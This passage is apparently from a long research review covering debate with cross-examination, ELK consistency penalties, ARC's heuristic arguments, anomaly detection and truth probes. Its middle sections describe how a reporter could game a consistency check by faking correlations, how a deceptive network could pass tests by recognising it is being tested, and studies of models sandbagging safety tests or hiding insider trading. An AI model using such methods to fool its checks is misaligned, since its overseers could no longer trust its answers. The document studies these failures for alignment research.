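A debater can ask an opponent to define an ambiguous term, but this stops working when a full definition is longer than the judge has time to read, because some ambiguity will always be left. In a debate about an iceberg with an air bubble inside, one debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower, "its displacement" increases, and the water spills over. The remaining ice does displace more water, but the water would spill only if the ice and air together displaced more, and they don't. The honest debater could try to explain this switch in meaning to the judge, but that didn't work reliably. The judge couldn't simply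 penalize vagueness either, since an honest debater limited to 250 characters will be vague too.

### Questioning a saved copy

Cross-examination works like this:

1. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of that debater.
2. Later in the debate, the opponent can ask the copy what the statement meant. The copy knows nothing that happened after the statement, including which part of the argument the debate went on to examine.
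3. The opponent can ask about ten times and choose which answer to show the judge. The rest of the questioning takes none of the judge's time.

In the debate about primes, Bob asks a copy of Alice to define "between 5 and 10" using <, > and =. The copy answers that it means more than 5 and at most 10. Bob then attacks the second claim and wins, because 7 is the only prime in that range. If the copy had included 5, he would have attacked the total.

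Alice could try to avoid this by having her copies give different answers. A reader compared such a strategy to a word-guessing game in which a player changes the secret word to another that fits the clues so far whenever the guesser gets close. A single player can get away with this, but two copies questioned separately will probably end up with different words.

Suppose Alice's copies say "only the ice" 70 percent of the time and "the ice and the air" 30 percent of the time. Ten copies would all agree less than 3 percent of the time, so Bob could almost always show the judge a contradiction. The judge assumes that at least one debater is completely honest, so a debater loses if compelling evidence shows that they lied. Alice therefore has to commit to an answer in advance or risk contradicting herself.

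She might also refuse to give a clear answer. But if she won't say whether a claim is true, Bob can quote her refusal when she later tries to use it. Barnes and colleagues thought some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat the rule. They found the rule promising in several practical examples, but they don't report how often it changed the result.

### People in place of copies

Developers can copy a language model by rerunning it on the debate up to the right point. The researchers working with human debaters in 2019 needed rules that would have a similar effect.

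One approach was to return to the round Bob had asked about whenever Alice gave an answer he didn't expect. Alice then settled on an answer, and Bob could choose different moves from there. A debate that ended without another surprise was equivalent to one in which both sides had committed themselves from the start. The approach required good faith, because a debater who was about to lose could keep sending the debate back.

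In another approach, Alice and Bob each had a partner who would leave the room while the two debated and wrote notes on what they meant. If Bob thought Alice had adjusted an answer to suit the later debate, he could challenge it. Alice's partner would then read the debate and notes only up to that point and write their own answer. Bob's partner would read the whole debate and guess which of the two answers came from Alice's partner. A correct guess would win the debate for Bob's team.

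Readers soon pointed out that a team with less than an even chance of winning could challenge any answer, because a blind guess would be right half the time. One reader suggested using yes-or-no questions, with a team losing if its two members disagreed. But then a team could agree to say "yes" to everything, or an opponent could ask something so obscure that two honest people would answer differently.

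The later version that Barnes and Christiano described dropped the guessing. When a debater was cross-examined about an earlier statement, a teammate who had seen the debate only up to that statement answered instead. This gave debaters a reason to write clear notes about what they meant, since the teammate would have to rely on those notes.

### From PSPACE to NEXP

Ordinary debate can't settle questions beyond PSPACE, because everything that commits Alice to a position has to fit into a transcript the judge can read. A computer could therefore find the best way to play by trying the possible transcripts one after another, reusing the same memory. Cross-examination can commit Alice to a position far too long to write down.

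A coloring puzzle shows the difference. A network has 2¹⁰⁰ points, and a short program determines which points have a line between them. Alice claims that she can color every point red, green or blue so that no line joins two points of the same color. In an ordinary debate, Bob names two connected points, and Alice makes up two different colors for them. She can do this for every pair, even if no valid coloring of the whole network exists.

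With cross-examination, Bob asks one saved copy of Alice for the color of the first point and another copy for the color of the second. Neither copy knows which pair he has in mind. If copies always give the same color for the same point, their answers amount to a table with 2¹⁰⁰ entries that nobody has written down, and Bob can expose a mistake in it by showing the judge two connected points with the same color. If the copies disagree about a point, he can show the judge their conflicting answers. The judge has to look at only two colors in either case.

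This puzzle is typical of NEXP, and the table is the exponentially long proof. Barnes and colleagues sketch a similar argument about a machine that runs for 2ⁿ steps and has too much memory for the judge to read. Alice can describe the state of the memory only vaguely. After a few splits, a huge number of exact states may fit each half of her story, but none fit both. Bob then can't tell which half to attack. Copies saved at the start commit her to every bit of the memory at every step, so Bob can follow the error down to a single step in about n splits.

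*Weak HCH accesses EXP*, a post from July 2020, compares several alignment proposals by complexity class. It puts debate with cross-examination in NEXP and amplification with weak HCH in EXP, the class of questions that a computer can settle in exponential time. EXP lies inside NEXP, so on this measure cross-examination took debate beyond what amplification could do.

But Bob also has to find the mistake, and in the coloring puzzle he may have to search through 2¹⁰⁰ points. This is why the result requires debaters with unlimited computation. Cross-examination stops Alice from changing her argument, but it doesn't show Bob where the argument is wrong, so it doesn't solve the obfuscated arguments problem.

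Brown-Cohen and colleagues also use the name "cross-examination" for their rule that Alice writes out a whole computation for Bob to check. The written record commits her as firmly as saved copies do, but she has to write it all out. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lists the original cross-examination rule as one of several alternative protocols in its complexity theory research agenda.

### Training models under cross-examination

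The NEXP argument describes perfect play, but it isn't clear that training would produce it. A dishonest Alice wants her copies to agree while surprising Bob, who is also a copy of the same model. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, where all four players are copies of one another and teammates lose unless they make the same move. Opponents can predict any move that teammates choose predictably, but teammates who choose at random usually fail to match. They thought that the cross-examination game had no equilibrium, meaning no pair of strategies that neither side would want to change, so training might keep shifting from one strategy to another.

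Bob also has to know what Alice's copies would say, or he can't plan his attack. One reader doubted that being a copy of Alice would tell him enough. If two copies of a person each had to solve a different puzzle quickly, each would concentrate on their own and know little about the other's. The reply was that the debaters could share their internal computation as well as their weights, perhaps as a single model with two outputs. This would also let Alice anticipate Bob's questions, but that should help her little if her answers have to agree whatever he asks.

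Early in training, both debaters will probably say some false things. If judges reward only complete honesty, a debater who becomes slightly more honest may gain nothing. Another reader thought the more blatant liar would usually slip up first, so training would still reward greater honesty. This depends on judges punishing false statements even when they barely relate to the question, and a debater caught in one will naturally call it irrelevant.

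### Comparing a reporter's answers

In ELK, Christiano and colleagues suggest running the same predictor on many inputs and looking for patterns in the reporter's answers that a person would find suspicious, rather than having an opponent argue against the reporter. For example, two plans for the vault might involve nearly the same actions and produce nearly the same video, except that a mistake makes the tampering obvious in one of them. A reporter that mentions tampering only in that case may be describing what people can see rather than what happened.

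The human simulator described earlier in the ELK report treats each input separately. Under the penalty, it would also have to account for its possible answers about other inputs, without knowing which of the exponentially many possible inputs the trainers will choose for comparison. Christiano and colleagues hope that keeping false answers consistent across all of them would take more computation than answering honestly.

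They compare this to the complexity class MIP, in which a weak checker questions several provers who may be working together to deceive it but can't communicate with each other. A single prover can work out the most convincing thing to say using a polynomial amount of memory, so one prover can't help the checker solve problems outside PSPACE. Two provers who don't know each other's questions need a story that holds up for every combination of questions, and in general they can't find a false one even in exponential time. Complexity theorists have known since 1991 that MIP equals NEXP.

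With two provers, the checker can test the coloring puzzle by asking one prover about one end of a line and the other prover about the other end. But without Bob to point to the bad pair, a checker who picked lines at random would almost never find a single mistake among 2¹⁰⁰ points. The proof that MIP equals NEXP solves this by rewriting the table so that a mistake anywhere causes errors in a large part of it. That requires writing the puzzle's rules as formulas, and nobody can write human judgment that way. Cross-examination doesn't need the rewriting, because Bob finds the mistake himself.

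The ELK report explains the consistency penalty through MIP rather than cross-examination. The two ideas share an author, Christiano, and a structure in which a questioner compares answers from copies that don't know what the others have been asked. The report cites the post on obfuscated arguments, which describes cross-examination, but it does so in a list of general work on amplification and debate. The idea that the penalty came from cross-examination is therefore an inference from the shared author and structure. It seems quite likely, but both ideas could also have come directly from the theory of interactive proofs.

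### A clue that people don't understand

An example in the ELK report illustrates the penalty. A robber will steal the diamond unless the SmartVault stops them. Across a certain set of plans, the vault has a 1 percent chance of stopping the robber and a 1 percent chance of tampering with the camera so that nothing seems to have happened. The diamond therefore looks safe about 2 percent of the time.

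Some of these plans have a feature X that seems harmless, such as reading the same location in the computer's memory repeatedly. This can corrupt nearby memory, which is the first step towards taking over the camera. People can notice X, perhaps with a lot of work, but they don't know why it matters, so they still think there is a 1 percent chance of tampering. The predictor correctly estimates the chance at 49 percent, so it forecasts a video of a safe diamond about half the time.

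The human simulator explains the predictor's videos as a person would. Before seeing a video, a person would consider a successful defense and a successful hack equally likely, so a video of a safe diamond is equally likely to mean either. Half the videos show a safe diamond, so the human simulator reports tampering in 25 percent of all cases and a safe diamond in another 25 percent. It hardly ever reports both, because either one alone explains the video.

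| When the plan has feature X | Human simulator | Direct translator |
|---|---|---|
| There was tampering | 25% | 49% |
| The diamond is really safe | 25% | 1% |
| Both | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Both, if the two were independent | 6% | 0.5% |

Christiano and colleagues put the human simulator's chance of both at 0.5 percent. Multiplying their other figures gives about half that, which makes the pattern slightly stronger.

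If the two events were independent, the human simulator should report both for about 60 of 1,000 such plans, but it reports both for about five at most. Nothing in the vault makes a successful hack prevent a successful defense. The negative correlation comes from the way people reason backwards from a video. The direct translator reports what the predictor believes, so its answers don't have this pattern.

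People could detect the pattern without understanding X. For each plan, they would ask the reporter whether it has feature X, whether there was tampering, whether the diamond is safe, and whether it looks safe. The frequencies of the 16 possible combinations of yes-or-no answers would show whether X makes the diamond look safe more often than people expect. If it does, they would penalize a negative correlation between tampering and real safety. If X makes the diamond look safe less often than expected, the human simulator's error goes in the opposite direction, so they would penalize a positive correlation.

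Real events are rarely this independent. The vault may have enough resources to stop the robber or hack the camera, but not both, and then an honest reporter's answers would be negatively correlated too. The human simulator's answers would still have a more negative correlation, but people would have to decide how much correlation was suspicious.

### Learning to look consistent

A reporter trained with this penalty might learn to be honest, or it might learn to pass the check. Christiano and colleagues describe how it could do the latter:

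1. Start with the human simulator's answers.
2. Look for clues, such as X, that would produce a suspicious correlation between two of the answers.
3. Work out whether the correlation would be positive or negative.
4. Change some answers to push it the other way, without changing what the video shows.
5. Repeat this for enough clues to avoid most of the penalty.

In the vault example, suppose the reporter claims tampering in 29.3 percent of the plans with feature X, a safe diamond in 29.3 percent, and both in 8.6 percent. The two events now look independent, so the suspicious pattern has disappeared, and at least one of them happens in 50 percent of the plans, which matches the videos. But the diamond is actually safe in only 1 percent of these plans, so the new answers are even more misleading than the old ones.

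The check can't distinguish this story from the true one because both are consistent. Christiano and colleagues suspect that there will always be some way to cheat, since otherwise consistency checks could establish the truth on their own. A cheating reporter might even look better than an honest one. People's ideas about the world contain systematic errors, so true answers will sometimes seem inconsistent to them, whereas a cheating reporter can adjust its answers to what they expect.

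Amplification also relies on consistency, but a person can check its answers to the smallest questions, and the larger answers have to be consistent with those. No person can check any of the reporter's answers about hidden tampering, so they can all agree with each other and still be wrong.

Even so, the penalty could work if cheating took more computation than honesty. Most of the work of cheating depends on how people think, so it doesn't grow with the predictor. The exception is the third step, learning which way people are wrong about X. To do this, the reporter might have to run the predictor on many inputs, which would take a lot of computation if the predictor were very large.

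Christiano and colleagues found a possible shortcut, in which the reporter uses an intermediate model whose picture of the world is slightly more complete than a person's. Suppose a person's picture of the world has size N, the intermediate model has size 2N, and the predictor has size 10¹² × N. If the compute needed to run a model is proportional to its size, a million runs of the intermediate model would take about 1/500,000 as much compute as going through the predictor once. Where the intermediate model's answers differ from people's, the people are probably wrong, so the reporter can learn which correlations to fake with very little compute.

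This makes cheating seem easier than honesty, but the argument assumes that a small model has information about the mistakes the check can find. People might not be able to find a check that requires the full predictor, but nobody has shown that none exists. Christiano and colleagues call their own argument "very far from watertight". They also see some value in a penalty that only makes honesty useful. If a cheating reporter had to work out the honest answer before producing a better-scoring one, people might be able to use imitative generalization to extract the honest part. They thought they had a less than even chance of improving the penalties enough for this. They were more excited about asking why a reporter's answers are consistent, which was the starting point for some of ARC's later work.

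The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, from a contest for new approaches, include a proposal that uses pairs of worlds with identical videos. In one world the diamond is safe, and in the other a hacked camera hides its theft. The human simulator answers from the video alone, so it must give the same answers in both. The proposal rewards reporters whose answers depend on what is really happening.

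This targets the human simulator's main limitation. But rewarding a reporter for different answers doesn't necessarily make them true. It could pass by letting some irrelevant detail of the predictor's computation affect its answers. People would still need a reason to think the difference in its answers was about the diamond.

### Questioning language models

Researchers can now put these ideas into practice with language models, which are easy to question many times. *Cross-Examiner* (2025) describes a system that tests whether a model's explanation of an answer fits what the model says next. It doesn't test whether the explanation is true. The procedure has five steps:

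1. The target model answers a multiple-choice question and explains its choice in ordinary language.
2. The cross-examiner breaks the question and the explanation into simple statements with a subject, a predicate and an object. One of these might say that a certain person was giving information.
3. It looks for patterns in the two sets of statements and writes yes-or-no questions based on them.
4. For each question, it also writes the answer that the target should give if it is consistent with its explanation.
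5. The target answers, and a checker looks for mismatches.

Suppose a model says it chose an answer because one person in a story was giving information. If it then says this person wasn't giving information, at least one statement is wrong. The mismatch is a good reason to distrust the explanation, but it doesn't show which statement is wrong or whether the model knew better, since a confused model can contradict itself without trying to deceive. Consistent answers don't show that an explanation is true either, because a model that chose its answer out of prejudice could invent a respectable reason and stick to it through every follow-up question.

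The test also differs from cross-examination in debate, where Bob uses a copy's answer to decide which part of the argument to attack. If the copy's answer is consistent, Bob can still win by showing that the answer is false. *Cross-Examiner* has no such second step, so the model passes if its answer is consistent.

To study honesty, researchers need cases where they know the model has the right answer. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) creates such cases with a game. In each round, the model gets an easy question, such as whether 7 is prime, along with the correct answer, and then gives its own answer. In the printed example, false answers earn one point and true answers earn none. After four rounds, two with false answers and two with true ones, the model has to say whether 10 is even. The prompt states that it is, so a model that says "no" can't simply be mistaken.

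The game tests for a flaw in lie detectors, which are methods for telling whether a model's answer is a lie. A model is normally unlikely to give a false answer to an easy question, so a detector could seem to recognize lies when it was only recognizing unlikely answers. The game reverses this pattern. In every pair of answers that the researchers compared, the model was more likely to give the lie than the truth, so a detector that always picked the less likely answer as the lie would be wrong every time. The average score was −0.001 for lies and −4.383 for honest answers. If these are natural logarithms of probabilities, they correspond to about 99.9 percent and 1.2 percent.

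These figures show that the test works as its designers intended, but they don't measure how well any detector performs on it. They also show a weakness in repeated questioning. If a model falsely answers that 10 is "odd" in 99.9 percent of cases, ten copies that have all seen the game will agree on that answer about 99 percent of the time, so someone who relied on their agreement would be misled.

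A copy that hadn't seen the game would presumably say that 10 is even. For cross-examination to expose a lie, the copy must lack whatever gives the model a reason to lie. This is often easy to arrange in a debate, because Alice's reason for changing a definition arose after she made the statement. It is much harder if the reason was there from the beginning. If a model learned in training to hide a certain fact, every saved copy would have the same habit.

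Even a contradiction between the two copies would need some interpretation. A model that calls 10 odd to earn a point may only be playing the game, without believing its answer. Here the researchers know the right answer and can see what the game rewards. If nobody could check the answer, they would know only that the model had given two incompatible answers, and they would still have to find out which one it believed.

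## Later work on explanations and on reading models' beliefs

Researchers can look inside a model instead of asking it more questions, searching either for the reason behind an answer or for an internal signal that tracks the truth. ARC has looked for reasons since the ELK report. Other groups have done most of the searching for signals, and they have often stated the problem the way ARC did.

A contest helped to spread that framing. In a first round, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people and awarded eight of those people a total of $70,000. By the end of February 2022 it had received 197 proposals. It gave 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, totaling $274,000. These numbers are evidence of interest more than of progress, since ARC then put nearly all its effort into an approach that the ELK report had already proposed.

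### Why a reporter's answers agree

A reporter penalized for inconsistent answers could learn to look consistent. In an appendix to the ELK report, Christiano and colleagues suggest asking why the answers are consistent. For example, people expect a diamond that is in the room at 7:10 to be there at 7:11, and both the direct translator and the human simulator will give answers that fit this expectation. The direct translator does so because something in the predictor keeps the diamond in place from one minute to the next, and the translator reports it. The human simulator instead looks for a story that a person would find coherent.

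Christiano and colleagues think of a reason as a way of verifying that a pattern holds. The crudest way is to run the whole model on many inputs and check. But if the predictor has one neuron for "diamond in the room at 7:10", another for "diamond in the room at 7:11", and a strong connection between them, pointing to that connection explains the pattern much faster.

Developers could then prefer reporters whose consistency has a simple explanation, or an explanation that depends on the predictor rather than the reporter. Alternatively, they could treat consistency as evidence that the reporter has matched the predictor's model of the world to the human one, since a reporter picked at random would rarely be consistent. But if the explanation shows that the reporter was searching for consistent stories, its consistency is not much evidence of a match.

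This would be hard for a dishonest reporter to evade, because the explanation would often include the reporter's guesses about what the trainers wanted to see. But Christiano and colleagues admitted that they couldn't say what a reason was, and ARC has tried to find out in much of its later work.

### Estimates that assume independence

A mathematical proof would be an ideal explanation of a network's behavior, but proofs are probably too much to ask for even with small networks. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, propose something weaker, a heuristic argument. It gives a best guess by treating two things as unrelated until somebody points out a connection. For two quantities X and Y, the default guess is

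𝔼[XY] = 𝔼[X] × 𝔼[Y],

where 𝔼 stands for the expected value.

Mathematicians use heuristic arguments to estimate how often x and x + 2 are both prime, by multiplying the chances that each is prime. The same method predicts that x and x + 1 are both prime infinitely often, which is false because one of them is always even. A heuristic argument can therefore make a false claim look almost certain, so its conclusions must be open to later correction.

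One of the paper's examples is a small circuit with three inputs, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The last step takes two signals, A and B, and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1. An estimator that works forward from the inputs, treating all signals as independent, gives A and B each a 3/8 chance of being 1. Its estimate for the output is then

3/8 × 5/8 + 5/8 × 3/8 = 30/64, or about 47 percent.

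The right answer is 25 percent, because the circuit outputs 1 for only two of the eight possible inputs. A and B have an input in common, so they tend to be 1 together. If someone points out that both are 1 in 2/8 of cases, rather than the 9/64 that independence would give, the estimate becomes 3/8 + 3/8 − 2 × 2/8 = 2/8, which is correct.

Trying all eight inputs would give the same answer but wouldn't explain it. For rare events, trying inputs may also be infeasible. Telling a chance of 1 in 2²⁵⁶ from 1 in 2⁵¹² would take about 2²⁵⁶ random tests, whereas a heuristic argument can sometimes tell them apart quickly. This makes heuristic arguments attractive for AI safety, where the most important failures may never show up in testing.

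Christiano, Neyman and Xu list six properties that a good estimator should have. For instance, it should respect proofs, and repeating an argument shouldn't change its estimate. They knew of no estimator with all six. Their best attempt, cumulant propagation, keeps track of the correlations that appear in an argument and assumes that the rest are zero. This can produce impossible estimates, such as a negative average for a square. Suppose X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1, and the correlation is 0.9 between X and Y and between Y and Z. If no argument has included the correlation between X and Z, the method estimates the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² as −1.2. Guessing a correlation of 0.81 for X and Z would give a sensible 0.42, but nobody knew how to make such guesses efficiently in general.

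A follow-up, *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024), adds the requirement that an estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors. If its own calculations show that an estimate is probably too low, it should raise the estimate.

### Are heuristic arguments an answer to obfuscation?

Heuristic arguments seem well suited to the problem of obfuscated arguments because they don't require every step to be certain. Suppose a dishonest debater argues that a composite number is prime by claiming that each range of smaller numbers contains no factor. An estimator that respects proofs can accept that the number has a factor while assigning each range only a small probability of containing it. The estimator rejects the debater's conclusion without locating the mistake, much as Bob does in prover-estimator debate.

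Heuristic arguments are easier to abuse than proofs. Suppose A, B and C are each either 1 or −1, and the estimator's initial estimate of their sum is 0. Somebody proves that A is 1, so the estimate rises to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, and a valid argument has made the estimate worse. A person who chooses which facts to reveal can usually make the estimate less accurate without saying anything false.

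Adding an opponent doesn't solve this. Christiano and colleagues imagine a long sum in which each term has a one-third chance of being 2 and a two-thirds chance of being −1, so the terms average zero. Later terms count for less, which keeps the total finite. Two debaters take turns revealing terms. The one who wants a high estimate always reveals a 2 and the other always reveals a −1, so each exchange raises the estimate, and it grows without limit. Unlike in an obfuscated argument, there is no hidden flaw, and both debaters tell the truth.

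To correct for this, a judge would have to consider how the debaters chose their arguments, which the estimator can't do. Christiano and colleagues hope that the problem affects only badly behaved quantities. They say that if it affected ordinary ones too, it would cast doubt on the whole project.

Heuristic arguments probably did not begin as a response to the failure of debate. Christiano and Mark Xu knew about that failure, since Barnes and Christiano thank Xu for taking part in many of the debates and helping to think through the problems. But the 2022 paper cites no work on amplification or AI debate. It credits the basic rule to a 2012 blog post by the mathematician Terence Tao, and it cites a 2014 manuscript by Christiano on probability and mathematics, which is older than his first post on HCH. It discusses interactive proofs, the theory behind debate, but mainly to point out that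 they often require provers with enormous computing power.

The paper gives two reasons for wanting heuristic arguments in machine learning: to estimate the risk of rare disasters and to solve ELK. The method itself came from an older interest in mathematical reasoning. ARC's use of arguments also differs from debate. A search would find the explanation in the network's weights and a program would evaluate it. No human judge would have to follow a long argument from a debater who may be lying, which avoids the problem of obfuscated arguments but doesn't solve it.

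### Looking for unusual reasons

The Alignment Research Center's next idea removed the need for a reporter. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* suggests finding out why the predictor normally forecasts a picture of a safe diamond, then checking whether a new forecast has the same explanation.

Normally the diamond looks the same from one frame of the video to the next because light keeps bouncing off the same stable arrangement of atoms. Suppose a thief swaps in a perfect copy between two frames. The video still looks the same, but the explanation is now that the thief studied the diamond and made a copy to match it.

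A detector based on this idea would work roughly as follows:

1. People collect cases in which the diamond looks safe and they are confident that tampering is very rare.
2. A search finds an explanation for why the diamond looks safe in these cases. It will probably have many parts.
3. People choose a small threshold that is larger than the share of cases that might involve tampering.
4. In a new case, the detector looks for parts of the explanation that it could drop while still accounting for nearly all the original cases, up to the threshold. If the remaining parts don't explain the new case, it raises an alarm.

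Suppose the threshold is 0.5 percent and the original cases look like this:

| Why the diamond looks safe | Share of original cases | Result in a new case |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 99.7% | Accepted |
| The vault stops a thief | 0.2% | Alarm |
| A thief tampers with the camera | 0.1% | Alarm |

The detector flags the tampering, but it also flags cases where the vault works as intended in a way that was rare in training. ARC considers this a severe problem because the point of using a powerful AI is to find solutions people wouldn't have found.

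A second sensor might help. If the diamond sits on a pressure plate, a safe diamond affects both the camera and the plate, whether or not anybody tried to steal it. A thief has to fool each sensor separately. The detector could look for where the causes of the two readings meet, and accept a new defense as long as it works by keeping the diamond on the plate. ARC set this idea aside until it had a better account of explanations.

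In principle, anomaly detection can separate what is true from what a person would believe. A person would believe the diamond was safe in both videos, but different mechanisms produced them. The detector only flags that something is unusual and doesn't identify what happened. People must choose the original cases but don't need to understand the new ones, so the method doesn't use amplification's assistants or smaller questions.

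The same method might catch a model that behaves well in training and acts against people later. When Filan interviewed Xu in July 2023, they discussed this hope and how hard it is to connect strange events inside a network to bad behavior.

### Estimating without trusting samples

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) says that about a third of its research in late 2022 went into defining heuristic arguments and another third into using them to detect anomalies. ARC's 2026 overview, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, however, lists anomaly detection as optional and says it is "mostly on the back burner". Its author can't explain how anomaly detection would work and doesn't think anyone else at ARC can either.

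ARC now concentrates on estimating what a network does on average from its weights, without assuming that its behavior on unseen inputs resembles its behavior on tested ones. The overview illustrates this restriction with a problem about the whole numbers up to 2³⁰. Each number scores 1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the problem is to find the average score.

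Suppose somebody checks 1,000 numbers and finds 520 scores of 1 and 480 of −1. The usual estimate of the average score would be 40/1,000, or 0.04. ARC's estimator instead starts by assuming that the scores balance out, and it counts each result only for the number that was checked, so its estimate is 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004. The 1,000 results have almost no effect on its estimate for the other billion numbers unless somebody supplies a reason to treat them as connected.

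This way of treating numbers makes sense for a network that might be deceptive, strange as it looks, because such a network could pass 1,000 tests by recognizing that it is being tested. A method that ignores this possibility will be most wrong in the cases that worry people.

The overview's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that for any type of network and any level of precision, some estimator that follows this rule does at least as well as random sampling, on average over networks with random weights. The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) best result so far is an algorithm for multilayer perceptrons, which are simple layered networks. It uses a form of cumulant propagation to estimate a network's average output more efficiently than sampling does. ARC has also found fairly general methods for several other estimation problems and has started a public contest to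 improve its algorithms for random networks.

This is solid progress on a mathematical problem, but random networks don't do anything useful. Trained networks have structure that makes them behave in ways a random network never would, and the estimator has to account for that structure. ARC is guided by what it calls the no-coincidence principle, a name it takes from the mathematician Timothy Gowers. The principle is that if a network does something very surprising, there must be a reason that someone could in principle point out. ARC acknowledges in the overview that it doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of turning such structure into a better estimate.

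The structure might also exist without anyone being able to find it. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond what the program does. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, inspecting them would not help anyone find the structure. An honest debater faces a similar problem when they know an argument has a flaw but can't locate it. ARC hopes to avoid the problem of scrambled weights by watching the whole training process and recording each piece of structure as it appears, before anything can hide it.

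### What ARC is betting on

If all this worked, ARC would estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe and train the model until the estimate was low enough. This aim differs from the ELK report's because nobody would need to ask the model what it believes. Somebody would still have to define a good outcome. The overview favors an AI that keeps the user safe, lets them learn and leaves the hard questions to their future self. This closely resembles the ELK report's chain of delegates, and is the part of ARC's current plans closest to HCH. The overview calls it the most neglected part of the agenda.

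Christiano returned to lead ARC in 2026. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he describes the work as two bets. The first is that every regular behavior of a computation has a good explanation, which he considers very likely. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the behavior, and he gives this less than even odds. The second bet is essentially amplification's requirement that a safe method be competitive, applied to explanations.

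He puts ARC's chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time at about 10 percent. Counting smaller benefits too, he thinks ARC's next few years of work might reduce the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20 percent to 19.6 percent. He presents the plan as a backup in case current methods fail before AI becomes broadly superhuman, which he thinks is 20 to 30 percent likely. They could fail, for example, if people can't recognize malicious behavior even when another AI points it out, in which case debate would fail too.

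Other people who have worked at ARC disagree about the second bet. David Matolcsi's *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* examines several obstacles but also gives a reason for hope. Through ordinary training, models somehow come to store separate facts in some cases, such as that apples fall and pears fall, and to replace them with a theory in others. Perhaps a similar process could determine what belongs in an explanation. *Steelmanning heuristic arguments* is by someone who spent about three months at ARC, admired the people and much of their research, and left unconvinced by the basic agenda. The post argues that ARC promises a language that joins statistical and logical reasoning seamlessly, but falls back on more modest claims when challenged. The results on random networks don't settle this dispute, and an explanation of even a small trained network would be much better evidence.

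### Probing for beliefs

The other line of work starts from activations, the numbers that a network computes on its way to an answer. Researchers train a probe, usually a very simple classifier, to read information from these numbers, such as whether a statement is true. A probe is a kind of reporter, so it has the same problem. In the ELK report, Christiano and colleagues warn that someone looking for a neuron that means "there is a diamond" might find one that means "a human thinks there is a diamond".

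An influential early method came from Burns and colleagues in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). It uses no labels. The researchers give a model a statement and its negation, and look for a probe whose two answers fit together. If the probe gives the statement a probability p and the negation a probability q, the penalty is

(p + q − 1)² + min(p, q)².

The first part is small if the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is small if the probe is confident. Across six models and ten question sets, the method was on average 4 percentage points more accurate than asking the models directly.

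Consistency has the same weakness here as in ELK. A probe that gives 0.9 to "the diamond is safe" and 0.1 to "the diamond is not safe" has a penalty of 0.01. A probe that reports what Alice believes about the diamond could give the same numbers and get the same penalty. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind showed in 2023 that this can happen. They added a character's opinion to each movie review in a set, and the method often learned to report that opinion instead of whether the review was positive.

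Mallen and colleagues ran a more direct test in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023). They trained models to make systematic mistakes whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. The models could still answer correctly, so the researchers could check whether a probe's output matched the truth or Bob's mistakes. They scored each probe by how reliably it ranked true answers above false ones. The best method recovered 89 percent of the difference in score between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75 percent on questions harder than those used to train the probe.

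This is good evidence that a probe can distinguish the truth from what one particular character would say. It is weaker evidence about the human simulator because the researchers knew the right answers, so a probe that tracked the truth and one that tracked a careful person's beliefs would both have scored well.

Later work used quirky models to test anomaly detection. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston and colleagues (2025) trained detectors on a model's activity in one environment, then used them to flag substantially different cases in another. They tried many ways of measuring and scoring the differences. Some detectors worked very well on some tasks, but none was effective across all the models and tasks. The paper concludes that the methods may be useful when little is at stake, but need to improve before they are used in higher-stakes settings.

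These detectors look for statistical differences in activations rather than explanations in ARC's sense. Their failures show that this simpler method is unreliable even when researchers have created the unusual behavior themselves, but not that ARC's version is impossible. A detector that caught every case would still only identify a change in how the model works, which may or may not mean that its answer is false.

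In another 2025 experiment, reported in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained probes on simple examples of honest and deceptive behavior by the language model Llama 3.3 70B. They then tested the probes on more realistic cases, such as the model hiding insider trading or deliberately doing badly on a safety test. With the threshold set to give false alarms on 1 percent of ordinary chats, the probes caught 95 to 99 percent of the deceptive responses. At that rate, a service with a million harmless chats a day would get 10,000 false alarms. The researchers don't think the probes are good enough to be a robust defense.

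Detecting deception is also a narrower problem than ELK. A reporter that has learned to report what people would believe can say that a stolen diamond is safe without intending to deceive, so a deception probe may have nothing to detect.

None of these experiments breaks questions into smaller ones or gives people AI assistants. Amplification influenced them mainly through the way ELK framed the problem. It could still help by providing better labels, as the ELK report recommends, because a probe can be distinguished from the human simulator only on questions where somebody knows more than the people who trained the probe.

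## How much these agendas owe to amplification

One defense of amplification is that it produced useful concepts, even though it didn't produce systems. Whether this defense holds depends on how far the attempts to build systems got, whether the concepts came from amplification, and whether they were worth several years of a small group's work.

### Learning from a program that splits puzzles

In 2018, Christiano and colleagues ran the full amplification loop on five kinds of puzzle. Besides the repeated card shuffle, the model learned to find the shortest path between two points in a network and to work out the value of a variable defined in terms of other variables. A short program split the questions into subquestions. The program always got the correct answer when it looked up a basic fact, such as where a single shuffle sends a card.

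The model trained with amplification learned all five tasks almost as fast as one trained directly on the right answers, though it used about twice as much computation per question. Direct training took tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification took between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the program that split the questions. At one a minute, a person would have needed 100 to 400 hours to answer those calls, and about 80 working years to supply ten million correct answers.

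The experiments show that a model can learn a task through iterated amplification without anyone giving it the final answers. But people already knew how to split all five puzzles into easier parts, so the factored cognition hypothesis was true for them by construction. Christiano and his coauthors say that the results provide no evidence about whether people can split interesting real tasks.

### Splitting arguments among people

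Ought tested the human half of the problem without any machine learning. In a trial that Ought (2020) describes, people judged arguments about film reviews they hadn't read:

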